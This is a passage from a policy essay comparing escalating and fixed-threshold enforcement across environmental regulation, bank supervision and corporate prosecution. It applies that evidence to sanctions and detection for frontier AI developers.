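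The simulations also bear on the economists' objection that a fine should depend on the harm and not on the offender's record. When the simulated fines matched the extra damage that violators caused, pollution damage fell by 14%, so the existing system is too lenient by that standard. But the average fine was 173 times as high as under the existing system. The EPA's actual fines are about thirteen times as high for high priority violators as for ordinary ones, though high priority violators' pollution does only 1.7 times as much damage. This steep rise makes sense if fines are costly to impose and the regulator wants to use as few as possible.

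### How far to trust the 164%

The $4.04 million estimate has a standard error of $1.19 million, so the true rise in damage could be much smaller or much larger than 164%.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that plants differ. In an earlier version of the paper, Blundell and colleagues ran the same experiment assuming that all plants had the same costs, and damage rose only from $1.54 million to $1.87 million, or about 21%. The larger figure arises because some plants find repairs expensive or care little about fines, and under equal fines they stay in violation almost indefinitely. Assuming that plants differ is more realistic. About 30% of investments were followed by another at the same plant within six quarters, against about 2% if investments were spread at random, and the version with identical plants could not reproduce that pattern. So the 21% is probably too low,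 but the gap between the two figures shows how much the estimate depends on the model.

The pollution figures are rougher than the enforcement records. The national emissions inventory appears only every three years, and the researchers could match it to 59% of their observations in the years it covered. They gave each simulated plant the average pollution of similar plants with the same status. If high priority violators pollute more partly because they are larger, the simulation would overstate the added damage when a plant becomes one. But the data also miss small improvements in how plants operate, and if escalation encourages those, its benefits are greater than estimated.

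The simulation supports a steep rise in fines between a first violation and a persistent one, but only up to a point. Doubling the fines for high priority violators would raise total fines by 13% and lower pollution damage by about 3%. The simulation does not change the inspection schedule, so violators still get extra inspections even when fines are equal. It therefore does not test Harrington's idea that a regulator can deter violations by moving violators into a group it inspects more often.

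The gains also varied by industry. To keep damage unchanged under equal fines, average fines had to rise by 284% for power and other utilities and by 1,094% for mining and extraction. A schedule that suits one industry may therefore not suit another.

### One fine and the mills that did not pay it

Blundell's model treats each plant as responding to its own record, but companies also watch what happens to others. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward studied water pollution from pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills in the state was almost as strong as the effect on the fined mill.

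Earlier studies measured only the fined plant's response and so missed most of the benefit. In a state with 20 mills that all respond equally to a fine, 95% of the improvement would come from mills that were not fined. Roughly 98% of mills were already meeting their main limits, so cutting violations by two-thirds removed only a small number. Still, Shimshack and Ward (2005) concluded that a modest increase in enforcement could bring a surprisingly large gain in water quality.

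They attribute the effect to the regulator's reputation. Mills cannot see how willing officials are to punish, so a fine on a neighbour raises every mill's estimate of its own chance of punishment, although the law has not changed. Alternatively, a state that starts fining mills may be getting stricter in other ways at the same time, and the mills may be responding to all of it.

*The Impact of Fines, Enforcement Actions, and Inspections on Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2002), an earlier version of the research, found that less severe enforcement actions achieved much less than fines, and that extra inspections achieved little. This is a problem for an enforcement pyramid whose regulator rarely goes beyond warning letters. It is a bigger problem for negotiated persuasion, because a private agreement with one company gives the others no reason to think that they will be fined.

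The high priority system can be reconciled with these economists' later finding that sanctions deter far more when regulators aim them at infrequent violators, because a steep schedule can work mainly by deterring plants that have not yet reached its upper levels. The small gain from doubling high priority fines suggests that plants already at the top are the hardest to deter. Together, the two results favour letting everyone see a sanction early and rarely imposing the most severe ones.

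### Larger penalties and daily penalties

Raising penalties is easier than raising the chance that violators are penalized, since a legislature or agency can do it without hiring anyone. The EPA sharply increased its penalties for hazardous waste violations in the early 1990s, but Stafford (2002), in *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations*, found that the increase changed compliance very little.

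One likely reason is that a company that doubts it will pay a penalty does not much care how large it is. The water pollution results fit this explanation, since a single fine there had its effect by making punishment seem more likely. But the evidence does not settle whether certainty always matters more than severity. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, notes that several field studies had estimated both effects without formally comparing them, and that some research, including laboratory work, had found severity to matter more. Unlike laboratory players, who are told the odds of punishment, a factory manager has to guess them and may guess that they are close to zero.

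China has piloted a penalty that grows with the length of the breach. Some regions used two-stage daily penalties, under which a company that had already paid a fine faced a further charge for each day it kept polluting. *How Transplanted Institutions Diverge* compares companies inside and outside the pilot regions, before and after the pilot began. Companies that had received a penalty significantly reduced their emissions, while the rest behaved as they would have under ordinary one-off fines.

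This is about as direct a test as there is of whether escalation reduces repeat violations. It did, at least among companies that had already been penalized once, but it did not deter first offences. Unlike the American paper mills, the Chinese companies apparently learned little from one another's penalties, so a regulator cannot assume that a tough penalty schedule will deter companies that have not yet been penalized. As with the mines, some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

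### Who decides where to look

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment that tested certainty, which is stronger evidence than a simulation. The researchers worked with the pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research network behind it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the board roughly doubled the number of inspections, bringing them up to the official minimum, and it had to assign the extra visits at random.

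Duflo and colleagues found that plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet their compliance rose only slightly.

Their explanation is that the board had already been sending its inspectors to the right places. In their model of its behaviour, half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The random visits went mostly to plants where inspectors had little to find. In their simulations, visits that the board chose led to three times as much pollution control as the same number of random visits. Like the 164%, that threefold figure is simulated, although it is based on a real experiment.

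Inspection may still matter despite this result, because the experiment added poor inspections to a system that already had good ones. The board's officials targeted plants well given what they knew, but Duflo and colleagues also found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

The Gujarat result supports giving regulators discretion over where to inspect, but the record is weaker for discretion over which violations count as serious. In 2014 the EPA revised its high priority policy and dropped the watch list. Dykema's *Clean Air Act Revision Makes Two Major Changes to Policy on Response* (2014) explains that six categories of violation replaced a complicated matrix, and that the new policy called for aggressive enforcement on faster timetables. Local regulators had less room to decide which violations were severe.

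Economists later found that plants' emissions fell more in the states that the revision affected most. Damage from industrial air pollution fell by 2.5% overall, a gain worth about $2.4 billion a year. The revision changed several things at once, so not all of the gain can be attributed to officials having less discretion over classification. But actual emissions did fall, and supporters of fixed thresholds have little evidence as good.

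The new definition also had a drawback. Mitchell Williams (2016), a law firm, describes a letter in which the Environmental Integrity Project and other groups asked the EPA's inspector general to review the policy, because a violation now had to last at least seven days to count as high priority. A plant could have a series of six-day releases without any of them qualifying. The policy also states that the EPA considers all violations important, but that does not help anyone decide which to pursue. A clear definition stops a lenient office from ignoring a violation that qualifies, but it also lets a plant know exactly how long a violation can last before it becomes high priority.

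### The part of escalation that pollution records leave out

These studies all measure visits, fines and emissions. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation makes a broader claim, that the way a regulator treats a company affects whether the company wants to comply.

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that researchers had rarely tested responsive regulation theory as a whole, although there is a good deal of evidence for its parts. In trying to make the theory measurable, they found that it could mean either tit-for-tat or "restorative justice", in which what matters is whether the regulator's response to a breach repairs the harm and keeps the company's respect.

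The EPA's system is close to tit for tat, and it can work on a company that cares only about money. The EPA's records would look the same whether a regulator followed its schedule of inspections and fines politely or with contempt, so they can't show whether manner affects compliance. The Australian nursing homes are the better guide to that question, because inspectors there worked under the same standards and sanctions, and compliance still varied with their manner.

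## Whether regulators use the sanctions they hold: evidence from finance

The EPA's records show how plants respond when a regulator moves them up a schedule of sanctions, but they show less about whether officials will use their strongest powers against companies that are large or difficult to punish. American banking offers better evidence on that question. Regulators can remove a bank's managers, restrict its business or close it, and in 1991 Congress tried to make them act sooner.

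### Tripwires for weak banks

*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. A bank's capital is roughly the money that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. In about half of the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of the problem. Regulators had a wide choice of sanctions but preferred to work informally with banks. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators took the strongest action available, and GAO judged that regulators could and should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases.

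GAO proposed tripwires that would require forceful action when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices. Congress passed a tripwire law later that year, reasoning that officials who decide case by case tend to hesitate. But it tied the main tripwires to capital instead of practices. The system, called prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five bands. The table gives the bands as GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) described them.

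| Band | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core ("Tier 1") capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of all assets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8 | Under 4 | Under 4 | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
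| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6 | Under 3 | Under 3 | Tighter restrictions, which can include dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of all assets or less | | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. A bank's worst ratio determines its band, so a growing bank with 9% and 6% on the first two measures but 3.5% on the third is undercapitalized.

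This scheme combines a fixed threshold with an escalating schedule. Sanctions rise in steps, but the bank's accounts trigger each step and officials have little discretion. Unlike under a strikes rule, a bank can reach the last step without breaking a law.

### Too late to prevent losses

The first serious test was the financial crisis that began in 2007. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest bands. Of these, 270 failed, 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the government's list of problem banks at the end of the period, and only 30 recovered.

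Congress wanted the system to protect that insurance fund. All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. The median loss was 29.1% for another 25 banks that failed without reaching the lower bands. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

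Capital was a slow signal. Nearly half of the banks failed after two quarters or less in the lower bands, and 40% of the 270 skipped the first of those bands altogether. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets, funded by $92 million in deposits and $8 million in capital. Borrowers stop paying $25 million of its loans, and the bank will eventually recover half of that. Its real loss of $12.5 million is larger than its capital, so closing it now would cost the insurance fund $4.5 million. But until the bank records the loss, its accounts still show capital of 8% of assets, comfortably above the 5% needed for the top band. (The numbers are invented.)

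Unpaid loans gave an earlier warning. At the end of 2007 they equalled 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed and 1% at healthy banks, and the gap had been widening since 2006. GAO built a model that combined several warning signs and applied it to early 2008. The average estimated chance of failure within a year was about 20% for banks that later failed without tripping the capital thresholds, and about 3% for healthy banks. But if those estimates were accurate and a trigger based on them had led regulators to act against every bank with a 20% risk, four in five of those banks would have survived the year without intervention.

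Comparing failed banks also misses some of what the thresholds achieve. Officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the lower bands, and banks that avoid trouble this way do not appear among the failures. State regulators also found it easier to close a failing bank when the law gave them a deadline, because they often faced heavy pressure to wait. In a joint review (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011), the banking agencies' inspectors general concluded that regulators had applied the rule properly. They attributed its weakness to its reliance on capital and the sudden severity of the crisis.

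Regulators could act before a bank reached a threshold. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and 2010, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within the previous two years, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no other enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22% among later failures, which suggests that regulators learned to act earlier.

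GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. After several banks collapsed in 2023, GAO told Congress that the regulators had considered such triggers but had not added any.

### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which lent mainly to technology and life science companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, and it had invested them in long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed it on 10 March, when its parent company had about $212 billion in assets.

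The capital thresholds did not reveal the bank's problems. GAO found that its capital measures were strong in 2022, partly because the rules let a bank of its size exclude declines in the value of some securities. Under the rules in force before 2019, its parent company's capital would have been $1.9 billion lower at the end of 2022.

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct. The bank and its parent had 31 open supervisory findings when they failed, about three times as many as similar companies. A finding is a written demand to fix a problem, and 12 of the 31 were of the more serious kind that calls for immediate attention. The Federal Reserve's dated list of findings and ratings shows that supervisors were slow to move from findings to stronger measures.

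| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Opened the oldest finding that was still unresolved at the end |
| July 2021 | Rated the parent company satisfactory in every category |
| Autumn 2021 | Made six findings on liquidity (the ability to pay out withdrawals), considered rating governance deficient, and postponed the decision |
| May 2022 | Made three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
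| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since 2017 and started planning a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Made the first formal finding on interest rate risk, after noting weaknesses in 2020 and 2021 |
| 10 March 2023 | Still had the memorandum in draft when the bank failed |

After more than seven months, supervisors had not completed a memorandum of understanding, one of the mildest steps available to them. Such a memorandum is a private agreement that regulators cannot enforce with sanctions. Federal Reserve policy presumes that a deficient rating will lead to informal action, but it set no deadline, and several offices had to agree on the memorandum's text.

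Supervisors gave several reasons for the delays. In autumn 2021 they thought a downgrade would be hard to defend a few months after a satisfactory rating. They told the bank that year to expect a memorandum on its information technology, then dropped the plan because they believed policymakers would not pursue it. Many said that since 2018 their superiors had expected them to lighten the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. The staff hours scheduled for supervising the bank also fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020.

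The bank had been breaching its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. A company that sets its own limit and runs its own test can often do this, and a regulator that checks only the result will not notice.

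### Arguments over the delay

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) traced concerns about Silicon Valley Bank back to 2018 and found that the Federal Reserve had issued no enforcement action requiring the bank to fix them. The procedures for moving from a finding to an enforcement action were often unclear, so GAO recommended measurable criteria. The Federal Reserve agreed but had not adopted them by November 2024. At that time, GAO was also urging Congress to consider requiring triggers for regulatory action based on something other than capital.

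Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has since hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to conduct another review of SVB's failure. She presented the first findings in September 2026 (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports that the firm blames a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors rather than deregulation. The 2023 review had named looser rules and a less assertive policy among the causes.

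The new review has so far mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already published a letter asking whether a fourth review was a waste of public money. In testimony released on 30 November, Bowman said the Federal Reserve was restructuring its supervision, according to *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026).

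Both reviews describe officials who knew about serious problems and delayed acting. The reviews differ on whether the officials delayed because of their own habits or because of signals from above. This affects the remedy, because clearer lines of authority would help timid staff but would do little if the people with the authority did not want to escalate.

### Two ways of acting too late

Prompt corrective action made regulators respond to falling capital, a signal that came too late. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had earlier signals, but no rule set a deadline for acting on them. Stricter capital thresholds would not have fixed this, since the bank's official capital looked healthy until the end. More supervisors might not have fixed it either, because the existing ones had already written 31 findings.

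The findings allow a rough estimate of what a different rule would have done. Suppose the Federal Reserve had been required to issue a public, enforceable order whenever an urgent finding stayed open for 12 months. Fifteen of the 31 findings were more than a year old when the bank failed, and five of these were urgent. The first order would have been due in June 2021, 21 months before the failure, but it would have concerned fixing vulnerabilities, which had little to do with the bank run. An order on liquidity would have been due in November 2022, four months before the failure. By then the securities had lost much of their value, so the order might have come too late to save the bank, though perhaps early enough to arrange a more orderly sale.

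The rule might also have led supervisors to write fewer urgent findings, because each one would have started a 12-month clock. The mine safety agency's lawyers similarly agreed to downgrade violations that would have counted towards a notice. Some repairs to a bank's computer systems take longer than a year, so a rule could allow an extension if a named official approved it and published the reason. Supervisors would keep some discretion, and the public could see when they had decided to wait.

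Both kinds of failure are easier to spot afterwards. A regulator that had ordered Silicon Valley Bank to shrink in 2021 could not have proved that the order had prevented a collapse, and the bank would have complained about the cost.

### The growth cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, is the best-known case of a regulator restricting the business of a company with a long disciplinary record. By 2018 it had spent seven years under two Federal Reserve orders over mortgage lending, loan servicing and foreclosures (Federal Reserve, 2025). In February 2018, after widespread abuses of customers, the Federal Reserve limited the bank's total assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The order also required the bank to replace three directors, according to Independent Banker's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). ThinkAdvisor (2025)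 called the asset cap an unprecedented punishment.

A cap gives a company a different incentive from a fine. A fine for past abuses costs the same whether or not the bank then repairs its controls, so it encourages repair only by making the next fine seem likely. A cap lasts until the repair is done. Suppose repairs would cost a bank $4 billion, and a cap costs it $1 billion in lost profit in the first year, $2 billion in the second and $3 billion in the third, as rivals pull ahead. After three years the cap has cost $6 billion, more than the repairs, and the bill keeps growing. A one-off fine of $3 billion would have cost less than the repairs and would already be paid. (These numbers are invented too.)

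The cap also moved the burden of proof to the bank. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank felt they had to build a case before they could act, whereas Wells Fargo had to show that its new controls worked, and pay for outside reviews of them, before the Federal Reserve would let it grow. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. RegReport's *Fed drops 2018 Wells Fargo enforcement order* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve ended the rest of the 2018 order on 5 March 2026, after the bank had completed two outside reviews.

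Wells Fargo once faced more than a dozen regulatory orders, and by March 2026 it had one public enforcement action left, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*. The two 2011 orders, which did not limit growth, lasted about 14 years, while the 2018 growth cap lasted a little over seven.

That comparison is only suggestive. The orders covered different problems but all ended within about 13 months of one another, so one general clean-up may have closed them all. A new chief executive, Charlie Scharf, arrived after the cap began and may have been as important as the cap, although the cap may also be why the bank needed such a chief executive. RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes Michael Barr crediting "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision". Barr had an interest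 in crediting supervision, because he had been the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision until February 2025.

No comparable bank went through the same scandals without a cap, so nobody can say how long the repairs would otherwise have taken. Seven years is a long time for customers to wait, and a cap keeps a badly run bank from growing without preventing it from mistreating its existing customers.

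Growth was the central risk at Silicon Valley Bank, and a director of its parent company told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag behind growth. The oldest of the 31 findings dates from 2019, just as the bank began to triple in size. A cap on growth at that point would have left the bank with fewer uninsured deposits to lose, but it would have looked extremely harsh because supervisors still rated the bank as satisfactory.

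### How often companies come back

The US Justice Department settles many corporate criminal cases without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, it files a charge but suspends it, then drops it if the company keeps certain promises. In a non-prosecution agreement, it agrees not to prosecute if the company keeps its promises. Both depend on the company believing that the department will prosecute if those promises are broken.

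In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Under her new policies, prosecutors would consider a company's whole record, including civil and regulatory cases and those of its subsidiaries, instead of only similar crimes. Monaco warned that settlement agreements "are not a free pass", according to ION Analytics' *Biden DOJ's New Approach to Recidivism*.

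The count shows that a settlement does not always end misconduct, but it does not give the rate at which companies reoffend. Suppose, for illustration, that the department reaches 50 major settlements a year, 15% of them with earlier offenders, and that 500 companies have settled before and 20,000 other large companies have not. Then 1.5% of earlier offenders settle again each year, compared with about 0.2% of the other companies, so an earlier offender is about seven times as likely to settle. These numbers are consistent with most companies learning their lesson and with past offenders being much riskier. Part of the difference would come from size, since a company with 200,000 employees has more chances to break the law than one with 2,000.

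The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), a business advocacy group, argued that data did not appear to support the new policies and that the policies would have serious unintended consequences. Its criticism of the data was reasonable, because a single percentage does not show whether treating earlier offenders more harshly reduces repeat offences.

### Boeing

The case against the aircraft maker Boeing tested the threat of prosecution behind these agreements. Two of its 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the government by deceiving regulators about a flight control system involved in the crashes, but deferred the prosecution. Boeing admitted in writing to every element of the charge.

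In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement. It had already filed the charge and had a signed confession, so it appeared to have everything it needed to escalate. At first it did, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The victims' families thought the terms were too lenient, and in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly over the government's diversity policies.

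His rejection helped Boeing, according to Fortune (2025), because the company could again dispute the basis for charging it, and the department had to negotiate a new deal. Six months later, in May 2025, they signed a non-prosecution agreement that required no guilty plea. Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion, and the department would drop the charge. Clifford Law Offices' *Families of Boeing MAX 8 Victims to Appeal Judge's Dismissal*, from a firm that represents the families, gives the penalty as $243.6 million and the sum for the families as $444.5 million. That leaves about $410 million for Boeing's own safety and compliance work, so the penalty was less than a quarter of the total. Fortune noted that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

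The department argued that a trial might end in acquittal. O'Connor called that argument "unserious" given the confession, according to The Texas Lawbook, but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he had no authority to stop the government from dropping it. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Two weeks later the families asked the full court to reconsider, saying the ruling let companies exploit a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The same court had rejected an earlier challenge as "premature", according to the families' lawyer, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), but when they returned, the judge had already dismissed the charge.

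Boeing therefore paid more money after its breach but no longer faced the criminal charge pending since 2021, whereas an escalating schedule would have made the sanctions harsher. This is one case, and its outcome reflects a change of administration as well as a court's objections, so it does not show what prosecutors usually do after a breach. It does show that a suspended charge, a finding of breach and a confession together do not guarantee the next step when prosecutors can choose whether to take it.

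### A register of repeat offenders

Officials cannot escalate against a repeat offender if they do not know about the earlier offences. Monaco noted that returning companies had often dealt with different sections of her department. In July 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to help with this problem among financial companies that are not banks, such as lenders and debt collectors. Companies under a final public order from a court or government agency over consumer finance had to report the order to a central register. Some also had to have an executive attest to their compliance, according to the National Law Review.

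The CFPB's nonbank registry rule took effect on 16 September 2024. After a change of administration, the bureau proposed withdrawing the rule in May 2025 and withdrew it on 29 October 2025 (*Registry of Nonbank Covered Persons Subject to Certain Agency and Court Orders*). According to Orrick's *CFPB rescinds its nonbank registry rule in full* (2025), the bureau reasoned that companies might pass the cost of reporting on to consumers, that it would have to pay to maintain the system, and that the register was not necessarily an effective way to monitor or reduce risks.

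The cost argument is hard to judge without figures. The rule covered only orders that were already public, so companies would have reported little that was new. This makes the register cheap to fill but less informative than it sounds. The claim that it might not work is even harder to assess, because the rule lasted 13 months. An official who wants to know whether a lender has broken the law in another state now has to search each agency's orders separately.

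## How far the evidence carries over to AI developers

Operators of power stations, mines and paper mills usually break rules to save money on repairs. A frontier developer's motive is more likely to be saving time, because skipping a round of testing lets it sell the model sooner. A penalty that got a paper mill to comply may be far too small to deter a frontier developer.

### What a week's head start is worth

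Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, or about $767 million a week, and releasing a model one week early raises that week's revenue by 1%. The developer gains $7.7 million. To cancel the gain, a fine has to be at least

fine = (weekly revenue × share gained × weeks gained) ÷ chance of punishment

With a 50% chance of punishment, that is about $15 million. The state laws cap penalties at $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois, while the EU's 3% cap would allow about $1.2 billion.

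The largest developers are now too big for this example. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that rate the company takes in $1 million every six and a half minutes. The other assumptions in the table are invented.

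| Annual revenue | Extra revenue from early release | Weeks gained | Chance of punishment | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 1% | 1 | 50% | $15 million |
| $81 billion | 1% | 1 | 50% | $31 million |
| $81 billion | 1% | 1 | 10% | $155 million |
| $81 billion | 1% | 4 | 10% | $621 million |
| $81 billion | 10% | 4 | 10% | $6.2 billion |
| $81 billion | 0.01% | 1 | 50% | $0.3 million |

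A state fine for a single violation is large enough only in the last row, where the head start is worth almost nothing. The EU's maximum fine, about $2.4 billion on these figures, is too low only in the fifth row.

Even the EU's ceiling on fines is lower than it looks, because the Commission must calculate it from the previous financial year's turnover. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If a company's revenue grows eightfold in a year, 3% of last year's turnover is less than 0.4% of this year's. Growth has slowed since then, so the problem may ease.

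The 1% is a guess, and OpenAI's recent sales suggest that it could be low. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with $50 billion in annualised revenue. This was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, largely because customers were disappointed with GPT-6.2. The shortfall is $12.5 billion a year, or roughly $240 million a week, so a successful model might raise revenue by 25% compared with a weak one. However, a company's hopes are a poor measure of what a successful model would earn, and releasing a model early does not make it better.

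Revenue also overstates the gain, because serving more customers takes more computing power. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company made an operating loss that quarter on revenue of $17 billion. But customers won during a head start may stay for years.

A sanction that costs the developer time avoids most of this guesswork. Let w be the weeks a developer gains by a breach, h the weeks by which a regulator then delays its next release, and p the chance of punishment. If a week's lead is worth as much on the next model as on this one, the breach does not pay when

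p × h > w

Revenue and the percentage gained affect the gain from a head start and the loss from a delay equally, so they cancel out. With a 50% chance of punishment, a delay of just over two weeks outweighs a one-week head start for a company of any size. With a 10% chance, the delay must be longer than ten weeks. The growth cap on Wells Fargo had a similar advantage, since it cost the bank more as the bank missed more business.

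So the size of the gain from a breach favours sanctions that restrict what a developer can do, under any of the three structures. It also counts against an enforcement pyramid whose lower steps are fines of the size states impose, because a developer could pay several of them and still profit from its breaches.

### Who would notice a breach

The chance of punishment is the hardest number in the table to defend, because developers produce most of the evidence about their own conduct. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers on the company's report, describes Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The gap led the company to revise its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders had little chance of finding something the company itself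 had missed for most of a year. If each such admission counted as a strike, developers would have a good reason not to look for gaps.

Regulators have few people to look for breaches. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If it dealt only with the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks, it would have three people for each. Three people at METR reviewed one section of one company's report and called their work "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Outside audits have barely started. Illinois will not require them until 2028, and the companies in the White House Accord have until the end of December to hire an auditor.

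METR has also had much deeper access, and its findings show how much a public document can leave out. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company put its central estimate just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

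The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but reached her view by reading the finished work, also thought a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

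This would make a weak case for a fine, because California's law excuses misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, and Anthropic's central estimate was below two. A regulator could do more by asking Anthropic to word the statement better in its next report.

Anthropic voluntarily let METR review its February report and publish its criticisms. METR (2026) then issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report along the same lines. A developer that faced a fine for every imprecise sentence might never have opened its records to reviewers.

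But Anthropic controlled the access. It could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A company with something to hide could decline to take part.

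Weak detection undermines fixed thresholds the most. A strike count includes only detected breaches, so at present a developer's record would partly reflect how candid it had been. Escalation has the same problem, though a regulator with discretion can at least treat a company that reports its own breach more leniently than one exposed by a whistleblower.

### A handful of companies

Shimshack and Ward found that when a state fined a paper mill, most of the benefit came from other mills improving their compliance. With five AI developers, fining one can influence only four others. Those four will certainly hear about the fine, and their lawyers will read the judgment, so each may respond more strongly than a mill did. Nobody has data on whether that makes up for there being fewer of them.

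Blundell and colleagues estimated the effect of escalating fines from records for 107,705 plants. Five or ten AI developers will never yield a sample like that, so whoever sets the steps in a sanctions scale will be guessing and should expect to revise them. This weakens the case for writing exact numbers of breaches into a statute that legislators rarely amend.

The small number of frontier developers is also an advantage. In Harrington's model, the regulator moves violators into a target group because it cannot afford to inspect everyone. A government could afford to keep inspectors at every frontier developer all the time. The two sides would deal with each other for years, and tit-for-tat works best in that setting.

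Regulating a company for a long time can also make a regulator dependent on it. A state that uses a developer's models to defend its power grid will hesitate to switch them off. This pull is already visible in California. The governor's office has promoted a partnership with Anthropic that gives state agencies and local governments a 50% discount, according to a headline carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, holds a separate elected office, which reduces this risk.

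Officials can also turn against a particular company. In February the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. When a separate order followed in June, some people suspected the government of targeting the company, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This is the best argument for fixed thresholds, since a published rule limits how far officials can favour a company or act on a grudge against it.

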